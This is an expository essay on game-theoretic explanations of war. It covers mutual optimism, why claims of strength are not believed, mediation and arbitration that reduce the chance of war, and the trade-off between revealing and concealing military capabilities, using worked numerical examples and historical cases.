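Their own account of how optimism leads to war starts with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They write about shares of a divisible good, but the argument also works for lottery odds. Suppose A makes the offer, and B's chance of winning a war is 75% if it is strong and 25% if it is weak. Each side loses a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. A strong B will therefore accept a lottery that gives it at least a 65% chance of the prize, and a weak B will accept 15%. A can offer 65%, which guarantees peace and leaves it a 35% chance. Or it can offer 15%, which a weak B will accept, leaving A an 85% chance. A strong B will reject that offer and fight, and war is then worth 15% of the prize to A.

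A does better on average with the lower offer if it thinks B is less than 71% likely to be strong. In general, this threshold is the difference between the two types' chances of winning, divided by that difference plus the total cost of war. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when its estimate of the chance that B is strong is below the threshold, and B optimistic when B is strong. In this model, war occurs exactly when both are optimistic.

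Fey and Ramsay had already objected to explanations of this kind. When B rejects 15%, A learns that B is strong and would now offer 65%, but the rules don't allow a second offer. If the two sides had a hotline on the eve of war, one of them would use it. Slantchev and Tarar give two answers to this objection.

Their first answer is that A may still be optimistic after a rejection. They add a middle type of B, whose chance of winning is 0.5. Suppose A thinks B is strong with probability 0.35, middling with probability 1/3 and weak otherwise. By their formulas, A begins with the 15% offer. If B rejects it, A knows that B isn't weak but still thinks B is about as likely to be middling as strong. If A could make one more offer, and it was final, A would propose 40%, and a strong B would fight rather than accept.

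Their other answer is to add the hot line to the model. If A is content with the way things stand and can reopen talks after every refusal, it can make useless offers forever without conceding anything, and B can never attack. That outcome is peaceful whatever either side believes, but it is absurd as a description of a crisis. A threat of war has an effect only if talks can end.

Slantchev and Tarar also think the comparison with betting is misleading. Someone who has rolled a 6 wants the other player to think the roll was poor, so that the bet will go ahead. A claimant with a strong army wants its rival to know the army is strong, because it would rather get better lottery odds than fight.

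### When either side can start a war

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, accept the more realistic assumption that either side can attack, and argue that mutual optimism still doesn't explain war. They object that in Slantchev and Tarar's model only one side has private information, and that A counts as optimistic if it expects its offer to succeed, not if it expects to do well in the war. They define mutual optimism in bargaining as the two sides' expected gains from war adding up to more than the prize, which means the optimism gap is larger than the total cost of war.

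By that definition, the offer example can produce a war without mutual optimism. Suppose A thinks B is 65% likely to be strong. A then puts its own chance of winning at 0.425, while a strong B knows that A's chance is 0.25. The gap of 0.175 is less than the total cost of war, 0.2, and both would do better with a draw that gives A a 34% chance than with war. A still gambles on better terms by making the low offer, because it expects 0.395 from that offer and only 0.35 from the safe one. A strong B rejects the low offer, and war follows.

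Fey and Ramsay compare the argument to saying that the light is on in a shared office because both students are there. Either student can turn on the light, so if it is on in some offices with only one student present, the presence of both doesn't explain it. They prove that in games where either side can start a war and the peace terms are fixed, any equilibrium with war includes some cases in which the two sides are not both optimistic.

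The inference a side should draw about its opponent is also reversed. If B is going to attack anyway, A's decision makes no difference, so A should choose as if B were holding back. In the example of strong and weak armies, a strong side attacks rather than accept a fair draw, so only a weak B would hold back. A strong A therefore puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and attacks. War now occurs in three of the four combinations, including the two in which one side is weak and privately gives itself a chance of only 0.35.

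Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, work out two further examples in which the alternative to war is an even split, worth as much to each side as a fair coin toss. In one, some countries can attack with a new weapon such as poison gas, some can only defend against it, and some can do neither. A country that can only defend at first gives itself a 57% chance of winning on average, because it would do well against a country that attacks with gas. But a country that could attack would already have done so, so if the other country has not attacked, it has no gas, and the defender's chance is 50%. Two countries that can only defend therefore keep the peace, even though both are optimistic at first.

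In the other example, both countries are pessimistic and may still fight. Two of the three types of country are sound and the third has a weakness that a sound country can exploit. A sound country gives itself a 55% chance of winning, and war costs 0.1, so war is worth less than an even split. Now suppose that each expects every sound opponent to attack. An opponent that holds back must then be vulnerable, and a war against it is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55. Every sound country attacks. (The same example also has a peaceful equilibrium, in which nobody expects an attack and none comes.)

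All these arguments assume that each side draws the right conclusion from the other's behaviour. Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, compares sophisticated players, who do this, with naive players, who infer nothing about an opponent's strength from its actions. The comparison is meant to hold without assuming a particular bargaining game. Serena likens naive players to bidders who suffer the winner's curse, paying too much because they forget that they win an auction mostly when everyone else has had worse news about the object. Serena also cites evidence that people neglect their competitors in other settings. For example, too many people enter contests when the task is easy, and eBay sellers tend to end their auctions when most bidders are online, which is also when they face more competition from other sellers.

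Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem still holds where either side can insist on the lottery, as the parties to a contract with a binding arbitration clause can. In that setting, rational claimants will not fight merely because both are optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar are right that war remains possible between states, or between princes with armies, and that private information can cause it by tempting one side to ask for too much. Their stronger claim, that war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic, holds in their model but not in general.

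We can still use the optimism-gap condition to check whether a given pair of estimates leaves room for a lottery. But p_A and p_B should be the estimates each side holds after considering why the other is still prepared to fight. Two strong armies with an initial optimism gap of 0.3 may then agree exactly on each side's chance of winning.

### Whether anyone can predict who wins

Rivals have more room to disagree when the outcome of a war is hard to predict. Scholars long measured relative military power by the capability ratio, which compares two states' material resources. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarized disputes end. They used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and report that it predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better.

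This result bears on Fearon's second source of disagreement, the complexity of war. Two staffs could have the same data and use it so differently that one learns almost nothing. But an order-of-magnitude improvement on a nearly useless measure may still leave plenty of uncertainty. Militarized disputes also include threats and shows of force as well as wars.

Lindsey's study of naval battles in the age of sail tests the optimism theory more directly. Nobody can observe what an admiral believed, but it is often possible to tell whether he could have sailed away. Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019) quotes Lindsey's argument that if both fleets could have left, observable measures of strength should not predict the winner, because a plainly weaker fleet would have gone. Those measures should predict the winner when only one fleet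 could have left.

Such a pattern would fit both admirals being optimistic for reasons outsiders couldn't see. It would also fit admirals who refused hopeless battles and accepted even ones under orders, so it cannot show on its own that overoptimism caused the fighting. The admirals who fought also weren't turning down a lottery, because their alternative was to sail away, which would not have settled who controlled the sea.

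*War Is in the Error Term*, an article that builds on Fearon's, takes the point about prediction further. If rivals can bargain away every difference both can see, only differences they cannot see are left to cause a war. The article therefore compares explaining why a particular crisis ended in war to explaining why a tossed coin came down heads.

### How overconfident people are

The two sides' biases add up. If p is really 0.5 and each side overrates its own chance by ten percentage points, the optimism gap is 0.2. A lottery can then be acceptable to both only if war would cost them at least that much in total.

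Dominic Johnson and his colleagues tested the effect of overconfidence with a computer war game in which 200 volunteers each led a fictional country. According to a New Scientist report that Daily Kos reproduced, overconfident players were more likely to go to war and did worse in it. A second copy of the report, *Overconfidence is a disadvantage in war, finds study* (2006), quotes the researchers as saying that those who expected to do best "tended to do worst". Men were more overconfident than women on average, but saliva tests found no link between testosterone and expectations within either sex.

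Professionals can be overconfident too, not just volunteers playing a game, who have little experience of war and little to lose. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that some 2,000 national security officials in a study were overconfident, and that two minutes of training reduced their overconfidence significantly. It adds that most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect the data they would need to find and correct such errors. A brief exercise cannot establish whether the effect of the training lasts and carries over to real crises, but if it does, the training would be a very quick way to narrow the optimism gap.

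Experience of war alone may not remove overconfidence. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, studied overconfidence with an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many interacting actors. They accept that overconfidence makes fighting more frequent and more costly. But it can also make an actor more ambitious and persistent, help it bluff opponents, and lead it to take risks that bring a net gain despite some failures. Overconfident leaders may therefore prosper often enough for the trait to survive, even though it makes a lottery harder to agree on.

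Training can reduce only the part of the gap that comes from bad judgement. If A is confident because it has a secret alliance, its estimate may be sound, and B will keep underrating A until it learns about the alliance. A could tell B, but B might not believe it.

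## Why claims about one's own strength are not believed

B has good reason to be sceptical. If A can get better lottery odds by saying that it is strong, it will say so whether or not it is true. Fearon's explanation of war depends on this temptation as much as on private information, because honest rivals could simply tell each other what they know and then settle. (A could let B inspect its troops, but B might learn how to defeat them.)

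### Asking each side how strong it is

Take the strong and weak armies from the last section again, but let each side be strong with probability 0.4 and let war cost each side 0.15. As before, each side knows only its own type, a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, and equals have even chances. Either side can start a war, which is worth the following to A:

| | B is strong | B is weak |
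|---|---|---|
| A is strong | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| A is weak | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Suppose somebody offers the rivals a fair coin flip for the prize without asking how strong they are. A strong side expects 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.53 from war and only 0.5 from the coin, so it refuses. A weak side accepts. The rivals avoid war only if both are weak, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so they fight 64% of the time.

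For any pair of armies, some lottery is better for both sides than war, so it might seem enough to ask each side which type it is. Suppose the two announce their types, and equals toss a fair coin while a lone strong side gets odds of 0.65. These are the lowest odds a strong side will accept once it knows that its rival is weak. If everybody told the truth, there would be no war. But a weak A that expects B to be honest can compare its own prospects:

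| What a weak A says | B is weak | B is strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| "Strong" | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

A weak side gains by claiming to be strong, whether its opponent is strong or weak, so every weak side does so. B then hears the same claim from every A and still thinks A is strong with probability 0.4. The two sides are left with the fair coin, which strong sides refuse.

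### Why no procedure can guarantee peace here

Fey and Ramsay show in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that when the losses from war are small enough, no procedure can rule it out, even one with cleverer questions or several rounds of offers, as long as each side remains free to reject the terms and fight.

The proof covers every conceivable negotiation by using the revelation principle, a result by the economist Roger Myerson. Suppose each side tells its type to a trusted clerk, who then makes whatever offers, threats and concessions that type would have made. If a weak side could gain by telling its clerk that it was strong, it could also have gained in the original negotiation by behaving as a strong side does. So if each side was already doing the best it could, it has no reason to lie to its clerk, and the outcome is the same as before. To show that no negotiation has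 a certain property, it is therefore enough to check the ones in which the sides report their types and honesty is their best choice.

Suppose that such a procedure never ends in war. A side's real strength matters only if it fights, so its odds depend only on what it reports. If reporting "strong" brought better odds on average than reporting "weak", every weak side would report "strong". Both reports must therefore bring the same average odds, and those odds must be at least 0.53, which a strong side can get by fighting. This applies to both A and B, so their average odds must add up to at least 1.06. But their odds can only add up to 1, so the procedure must sometimes end in war.

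A side may also learn something about its rival from the odds it is offered, but this doesn't help. A strong side might accept poor odds if they suggested that its rival was strong too, but it would then want better odds whenever the offer suggested a weak rival. Averaged over all the offers it might receive, war is still worth 0.53 to it.

Fey and Ramsay's condition is that peace can be guaranteed only if the two sides' war costs add up to at least the optimism gap between their strongest types. The gap is based on each type's initial estimate, before it learns anything about the other side. A strong A gives itself a 0.68 chance of winning, and a strong B puts A's chance at 0.32, so the gap is 0.36. The war costs here add up to 0.30, so peace cannot be guaranteed.

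If war cost each side 0.18 instead of 0.15, a strong side would expect exactly 0.5 from fighting and would accept a fair coin toss. The same would happen if strong sides were more common. When each side is strong half the time, a strong side expects 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.5 from war. Peace is harder to guarantee when strong sides are rarer, because a strong side is then more likely to face a weak opponent.

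An outsider could also pay to close the gap. In the example, paying each side 0.03 of the prize's value if it accepts the coin toss would satisfy everybody. Fey and Ramsay warn that when the costs of war are low, the subsidy needed can come close to the value of the whole prize.

Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, gives a compact version of the proof and extends it to leaders who do not suffer from war as their citizens do. Suppose that in the example the leaders decide alone. If they feel only half of the war cost, the strongest type of leader expects 0.605 from war, and the combined expectations of two such leaders exceed the value of the prize by even more than before. If they feel a fifth more than the full cost, the strongest type expects 0.50, and both leaders would accept a fair coin toss. Liu also finds that the penalty voters may impose on a leader who backs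 down has no effect on whether a peaceful settlement is possible.

### When only the war costs are secret

The difficulty comes from uncertainty about strength. Fey and Ramsay show that a peaceful procedure always exists when both sides know p and are unsure only about each other's costs. The rivals can use Powell's lottery, with odds equal to p. Both prefer it to war whatever their costs are, so nobody has to ask about them.

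Being determined can't improve a side's odds in the draw either. If the costs of war might be as low as zero, every type of A must receive average odds of exactly p, because a type of A with zero costs won't accept less than p and a type of B with zero costs won't accept less than 1 − p. A side with low costs can expect to do better than one with high costs only under procedures that sometimes end in war.

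Fey and Ramsay use the 1973 Arab-Israeli war as an example of uncertainty about strength. After the 1967 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. Neutral experts could not have set a lottery's odds equal to p in advance, because part of what determined p was secret.

### Open talks that sometimes break down

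If the sides will accept some risk of war, they can make honesty worthwhile. Suppose they announce their types simultaneously, as before. A fair coin still decides between equals, and a lone strong side still has a 0.65 chance of winning the prize. But now, if both say they are strong, the talks break down with some probability and war follows. If the talks don't break down, the sides toss the coin.

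A weak side that claims to be strong raises its lottery odds by 0.15, whether its rival is weak or strong. But if the rival is strong, the lie may lead to a war worth 0.05 instead of a coin toss worth 0.50. The rival is strong 40% of the time, so if talks between two sides that both claim to be strong break down with probability w, the risk of war lowers the liar's expected payoff by 0.4 × 0.45 × w = 0.18w. A weak side has no incentive to lie once 0.18w reaches 0.15, so w must be at least 5/6. Both sides are strong 16% of the time, so at w = 5/6 the chance of war is about 13.3%, down from 64% without open talks.

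Nobody lies under this arrangement, so every war is between two sides that told the truth. Both would have been better off tossing a fair coin, which is worth 0.50 to each of them, compared with 0.35 for war. But if they always tossed a coin, weak sides would start claiming to be strong again. War can discourage lying without too much loss because a pretender loses 0.45 when talks collapse, while a side that really is strong loses only 0.15.

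A breakdown rate of 5/6 needs a random event that neither side controls, which the rivals could create themselves. For example, they could each name a number from 1 to 6 at the same moment, add the two, and take the remainder after dividing by 6. If either side picks at random, the other can't influence the result.

These figures come from putting the example's numbers into the formulas in Hörner, Morelli and Squintani's *Mediation and Peace* (2015). In their model, war shrinks the prize and does the sides no other harm, but the value of war to each type can be made the same as in the example. They prove that 5/6 is the best the sides can do if they speak to each other once, at the same moment, and tell the truth.

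The odds must also discourage a strong side from pretending to be weak, waiting for its rival to admit weakness, and then attacking. In the example, a strong side gets 0.53 from this trick, slightly less than the 0.54 it gets by being honest. The trick can become tempting when strength is rare and war is costly. If each side is strong only a fifth of the time and war costs each 0.20, a strong side facing a weak one would accept odds of 0.60, but the best open talks have to give it 0.62 so that it has no reason to hide its strength.

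### A mediator who keeps secrets

A mediator can do better than open talks, even with no power to impose anything. Each side reports its type in private, and the mediator then recommends odds without revealing what the other side said. In the example, Hörner and colleagues' formulas give these rules:

- If both sides are weak, they toss a fair coin.
- If only one is strong, the mediator recommends odds of 0.65 for it three times in four, and a fair coin otherwise.
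- If both are strong, the mediator walks away with probability 5/8, and they fight. Otherwise the mediator recommends a fair coin.

War now happens in 5/8 of 16% of cases, or 10%.

When the mediator recommends a fair coin to a strong side, that side doesn't know whether its rival is weak or strong. The two are equally likely, because 0.6 × 1/4 and 0.4 × 3/8 both come to 0.15. War is worth 0.65 against a weak rival and 0.35 against a strong one, which averages 0.50, so the strong side is willing to toss the coin. It would refuse if it knew its rival was weak.

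The lone strong side therefore gets average odds of 0.6125 instead of 0.65. A weak side then gains only 0.1125 on average by pretending to be strong, so a smaller risk of war, 0.1125/0.18 = 5/8, is enough to deter the lie. The mediator could not lower the odds further, because a strong side would then do better by refusing to take part.

An arbitrator, whose decisions are binding, could give any strong side that faces a weak one odds of 0.6125. The strong side would resent this on learning that its rival was weak, but it would have to accept. The chance of war is again 10%. Hörner and colleagues prove that, in general, the best mediator achieves exactly as much peace as the best arbitrator, although nobody has to obey a mediator. This is encouraging for disputes between states, which rarely have a court that both must obey.

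Confidentiality doesn't always help. With the example's winning chances and war costs, a mediator improves on open talks only if each side's probability of being strong is between a third and a half. Below a third, the best open talks do equally well, and from a half upwards a fair coin keeps the peace without any talks. Hörner and colleagues also show that the sides can't match the mediator by sometimes lying at random in a single exchange of messages. They found no improvement in simulations of two rounds, but they haven't proved in general that longer conversations can't do better.

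A mediator's secrecy also doesn't help when the private information is only about costs. Hörner and colleagues point out that Fey and Ramsay had found no benefit in this case from shuttle diplomacy, where a mediator meets the sides separately. If p is known, A's value for war doesn't depend on what kind of opponent B is, so A has nothing to infer from the mediator's silence.

When both sides report that they are strong, the mediator must sometimes leave and let them fight, even though a fair coin toss would suit them both. Since the mediator leaves only after two strong reports, each side could then infer that the other is strong and that both would accept the toss. Fey and Ramsay's earlier objection about a hotline applies here. If the rivals could still call each other, they might agree to toss the coin, and the threat that kept the weak honest would disappear. In the model they fight because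 each expects the other to attack, and neither can stop a war alone.

Hörner and colleagues accept that this is a serious limitation. They say mediators and disputants often recognise the value of a commitment to quit, but that a mediator who can't make one may achieve no more than direct talks would. An arbitrator who can't make one does even worse, because in their model the sides would never agree to arbitration.

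Hörner and colleagues cite figures from the International Crisis Behavior project showing that mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those after 1990. They suggest that the value of confidentiality may explain why mediation is so common, but the figures don't show how many of those mediators kept secrets or would have walked away.

### Offers that favour one side

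A third party who can't hold private meetings might propose odds for each side to accept or reject. In the example, a fair coin leads to war 64% of the time. Odds of 0.65 for A lead to war less often, even though the two sides look the same from outside. B accepts its 0.35 chance only if it is weak. Knowing this, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, because even a strong A gets no more than 0.65 by fighting a weak B. War happens only when B is strong, which is 40% of the time.

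A fair coin toss does not satisfy a strong A or a strong B, whereas a lottery weighted towards A satisfies a strong A but not a strong B. To keep the procedure fair, the rivals could first toss a coin to decide which of them the lottery will favour.

Kamranzadeh and Zheng (2023), in *Unequal Peace*, find a similar advantage in a model where the sides choose how hard to fight. The side that exerts more effort wins, and the same effort is a greater burden for a weak side. A mediator proposes a split of the prize without asking the sides anything. Each side publicly accepts or refuses, and they fight unless both accept. The mediator aims to maximize the two sides' total payoff, whether from fighting or from peace.

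In this model, a side's answer affects the fight that may follow. A weak side wants its rival to think it is strong, because the rival may then give up with little fight. A strong side wants to look weak, so that the rival becomes complacent and puts in little effort. Slantchev and Tarar's claimant wanted its strength to be known, but it was still bargaining over the terms. A side that accepts a proposal and has to fight anyway may have revealed that it is weak.

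Kamranzadeh and Zheng prove that when each side is weak with a probability between 2/3 and 3/4, the best proposal offers one side a share equal to that probability. If both are weak with probability 0.7, for example, one side is offered 0.7 and the other 0.3. The favoured side accepts whatever its type, so its answer reveals nothing. The other side knows that accepting will prevent a fight, so it need not worry about looking weak. By their formulas, in this example a strong side always refuses the smaller share and a weak one refuses it about 29% of the time, so the two still fight in half of all cases.

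The proposed shares could work equally well as lottery odds. Kamranzadeh and Zheng assume that peace cannot be guaranteed, and say an equal split may be best when the probability of being weak is close to a half or close to one.

They mention the Beagle Channel dispute between Argentina and Chile. The Pope proposed giving Chile all the disputed islands and Argentina navigation rights and a share of the resources in part of the sea. Chile accepted immediately, and Argentina after some reluctance. The case resembles the model, but one settlement can't show that a more even proposal would have failed.

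### Does peacemaking encourage arming?

So far each side has been strong with a fixed probability of 0.4. In reality, a claimant decides whether to build an army, and the procedure it expects to face may affect that decision. This table gives the average payoff to each type in the example, as a fraction of the prize:

| Procedure | Chance of war | Weak side | Strong side | Advantage of being strong |
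|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, no questions | 64% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Odds of 0.65 for a side chosen by coin toss | 40% | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Open talks | 13.3% | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Confidential mediator or binding arbitrator | 10% | 0.455 | 0.53 | 0.075 |

Almost all the benefit of avoiding war goes to the weak side. A strong side can always get 0.53 by fighting, and none of these procedures gives it much more than that. Based on these figures, peacemaking should make arming less attractive.

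If talks make a dispute less likely to end in war, a claimant may also be more willing to arm and press its claim. When the rivals choose whether to arm before they meet, open talks can make each dispute safer and still lead to more war overall, because more rivals are armed. The example doesn't show this because it holds the number of strong sides fixed when comparing payoffs. Whether talks encourage arming seems to depend on what the rivals would have done without talks.

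Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2012) challenge the common view that mediation is a weak institution in *Mediation and Strategic Militarization*. One argument for that view is that mediators can't enforce their recommendations, but this matters less than it seems if a mediator can achieve as much as an arbitrator. Another is that mediators arrive after a dispute has begun, too late to discourage arming.

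Expecting a mediator may still discourage a claimant from building an army. In open talks, a strong side always learns when its rival is weak and gets a 0.65 chance of the prize. With a confidential mediator it sometimes has to settle for a fair coin toss, so strength is worth less. If an army costs 0.09 of the prize and 40% of rivals are strong, an army is worth building for a claimant who expects open talks but not for one who expects a confidential mediator.

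## Revealing strength or keeping it secret

A claimant may be able to prove that it is strong even if its rival doesn't believe what it says. It can, for example, open its arsenals to the rival's officers or explain how it plans to win. A weak side has nothing comparable to show, so such proof should convince the rival. But the inspection also shows the officers where the weapons are, and a rival that knows the plan can prepare for it.

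### Japan and Russia in 1904

Fearon illustrates the problem with the war between Japan and Russia, which were competing over Korea and Manchuria. On the eve of the war, Russian leaders thought their forces could almost certainly beat Japan's, and most European observers agreed. At the imperial council of 4 February 1904 that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Few senior Japanese were much more confident, and the navy asked for a two-week delay to even the odds at sea.

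The two sides' estimates of their own chances therefore added up to well over one, though neither side was eager to fight. The Tsar and his advisers thought an Asian war would waste resources in the wrong part of the world. Japan made repeated offers, and almost all historians who have studied the case closely think it would have compromised if Russia had. Russia made no real concessions in its 1903 proposals because its leaders believed that Japan was too weak to attack and would settle for less. Fey and Ramsay's dice players learn from each other's readiness to bet, but Russia's leaders could not learn from Japan's readiness to fight because they did not believe Japan would attack.

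Much of the disagreement came from what only Japan knew. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia, which its officers had used to plan an offensive. Japanese leaders also knew how much a decade of reform, training and investment had improved an army with little experience of war. Among Europeans, only the British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had a good idea of this. The historian Ian Nish suggests that Russian scorn for the Japanese army may have come partly from Japan's deliberate secrecy.

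The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced that its troops were excellent. If Japan had explained how it meant to win, Russia could have prepared, and Japan might have lost the advantage that gave it even a fifty-fifty chance.

Fearon thought it plausible that this trade-off explains some disagreements about strength, but said nobody had worked out the theory. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites later work by Slantchev and by Lindsey showing that a state may hide its strength, even if this leads to war, to keep its opponent from taking effective countermeasures.

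### What proof costs

Suppose A knows that p is 0.5, B believes it is 0.1, and war would cost each side 0.1. (Fearon gives no figure for the Russian estimate, but 0.1 is a reasonable reading of "almost certainly".) A needs lottery odds of at least 0.4 and B will allow at most 0.2, so they fight, and war is worth 0.4 to A.

A could instead prove its strength, but this would reduce its real chance of winning by L. Both sides would then agree that p is 0.5 − L, and the acceptable range would run from 0.4 − L to 0.6 − L. If they choose the middle of the range, the draw is worth 0.5 − L to A. This is at least as good for A as going to war without proving its strength when L is no more than 0.1, A's war cost.

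| | No proof | Proof, L = 0.05 | Proof, L = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's real chance of winning a war | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Acceptable range | None | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Outcome | War | Draw at 0.45 | Draw at 0.35 |
| Worth to A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Worth to B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

A reveals its strength if the loss is 0.05, but keeps it secret and fights if the loss is 0.15. In the second case, proving its strength would have raised B's prospects from 0.40 to 0.65 but left A worse off.

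The limit on L depends on how the rivals share what they save by not fighting. If their war costs differ and they still choose the middle of the range, the limit is the average of the two costs. If B can dictate the odds after seeing the proof, it will offer A only 0.4 − L, so A will never reveal anything that weakens A. If A can dictate the odds, it gets 0.6 − L and will reveal its strength if L is at most 0.2.

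With a loss of 0.15, A would therefore provide proof if it could be sure of odds between 0.40 and 0.45 afterwards. Once B had seen the proof, it would prefer such a draw to war. B might promise these odds in advance, because it doubts that A can prove anything. But once A has revealed its secret, B will be tempted to reopen the bargaining and ask for the middle of the range.

Surprise can also narrow the range of acceptable odds, even when the two sides agree on the chances and costs of war. Fearon shows that if attacking first raises a side's chances, a settlement must offer each side at least what it could get by attacking first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.5 if it strikes first and 0.35 if B does, and war costs each side 0.1 of the prize's value. A then needs lottery odds of at least 0.40, and B will allow A at most 0.45. If A's chance when B strikes first is only 0.25, B will allow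 at most 0.35, so at any odds at least one side will prefer to attack.

### When silence looks like weakness

If A could prove its strength but doesn't, B may conclude that A is weak. Economists call this reasoning unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked it out in 1981.

Suppose B thinks that A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. A knows which it is and can prove it without giving anything up, and A's odds in the lottery equal B's estimate of that chance. If every A kept quiet, B's estimate would be the average, 0.3, so an A whose chance is 0.5 would offer proof. B would then know that a silent A's chance is 0.1 or 0.3 and lower its estimate to 0.2, so an A whose chance is 0.3 would offer proof too. Only an A whose chance is 0.1 would stay silent, and B would estimate that chance correctly.

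This still works if offering proof lowers A's winning chance by 0.05. An A at 0.5 gets 0.45 by proving its strength and 0.40 by fighting, and an A at 0.3 gets 0.25 by proving its strength and 0.20 by fighting. If proof lowers the chance by 0.15, they get only 0.35 and 0.15 by offering it, so both would rather fight. Every A then keeps quiet, and a silent A is as likely to be strong as weak. If B still treats silence as a sign of weakness, it may end up fighting the strongest A.

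In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) list other conditions that can stop the unravelling. B may not know whether A has any proof to offer, or may be too naive to wonder why A is silent. The paper itself is about the case where the informed side gains nothing by revealing everything. For example, a buyer who proves exactly how much she would pay can expect the seller to charge her that much. A claimant would be in much the same position if its rival could dictate the odds. Ali and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions of this kind, voluntary disclosure can lead to almost any outcome that a rule for releasing information, fixed in advance, could produce, from complete openness to complete silence.

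Unravelling also depends on the other side's ability to adjust its response in small steps. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give the example of a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. The product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she will buy the add-on too if she expects a quality of at least 0.75. If the seller profits only from selling both, he only has to prove that the quality is above 0.5. The buyer then expects 0.75 and buys both, so a seller with a better product gains nothing by proving more.

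If the rivals can only fight, give way or toss a fair coin, a strong A might stop revealing evidence once it has shown enough to get the coin toss. A weighted lottery gives A a reason to reveal more, because B can raise A's odds a little for each additional piece of evidence. But Shishkin and colleagues find that full disclosure remains a possible outcome even when there are only a few possible responses, so we cannot predict from the theory alone how much a claimant will reveal.

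### Secret weapons

How much a side loses by proving its strength depends on the source of that strength. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), Green and Long distinguish ordinary weapons from clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an opponent knows about them. A new tank still works if the enemy learns about it, but a cyberattack that exploits a flaw in the enemy's missiles may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw.

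In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, but kept this secret because it feared the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring then revealed it to the Soviets, and the United States needed years to recover part of the capability.

Green and Long suggest that, before revealing a capability, governments ask whether it is unique and how easily an adversary could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so Washington kept it secret. But when the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to expose Moscow's lies about the attack. The ability to intercept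 them was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures and encryption.

Answering these two questions gives a rough estimate of L. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) applies the same idea to long peacetime rivalries. It concludes that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if the state might be able to duplicate that capability and its adversary may struggle to respond. Its historical case is Cold War anti-submarine warfare. In *Article Review 145* (2020), Holmes points out that in a long rivalry a show of strength also impresses allies and voters. States may therefore have reasons to reveal a weapon that would not apply in a single dispute over a prize.

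A state can also try to show what a weapon does without showing how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had a system to counter the aircraft. Holmes also recommends partial disclosure, such as convincing others that a missile can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding its technical data. But this probably would not settle lottery odds, because if B knows that A spreads false details about its aircraft, B has reason to doubt what A shows about their performance.

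Secrecy can also make A's own estimate less accurate. Holmes notes that a force that has never practised with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly. Green and Long report that very few American officials know about all the country's secret programmes, and that participants in classified war games may have to trust that a secret weapon will work.

### Inspections that reveal too much

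Coe and Vaynman study the same trade-off in arms control, asking why rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons when both would save money by doing so. In their model, one state can secretly try to arm, and the other offers it concessions not to. Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they also improve the inspecting state's prospects if it decides to attack. Inspectors must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would rather use what they learned to attack than keep the agreement. If inspections carried no military risk, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. If the risk rises quickly with access, there may be no level of inspection that meets both conditions.

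Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war shows how an observer can misread a refusal to give proof. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, and senior American officials concluded that it had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect his regime. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The inspectors also needed access to the office that handled Saddam's personal security, because it was also responsible for concealing the weapons programmes.

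Coe and Vaynman say that without this danger, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. This seems too strong, because they also report that Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have got in the way.

In the 1930s, Britain resisted inspections partly to hide that its stocks of war material had, in the Admiralty's words, "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, because spies and newspapers could count those without inspections.

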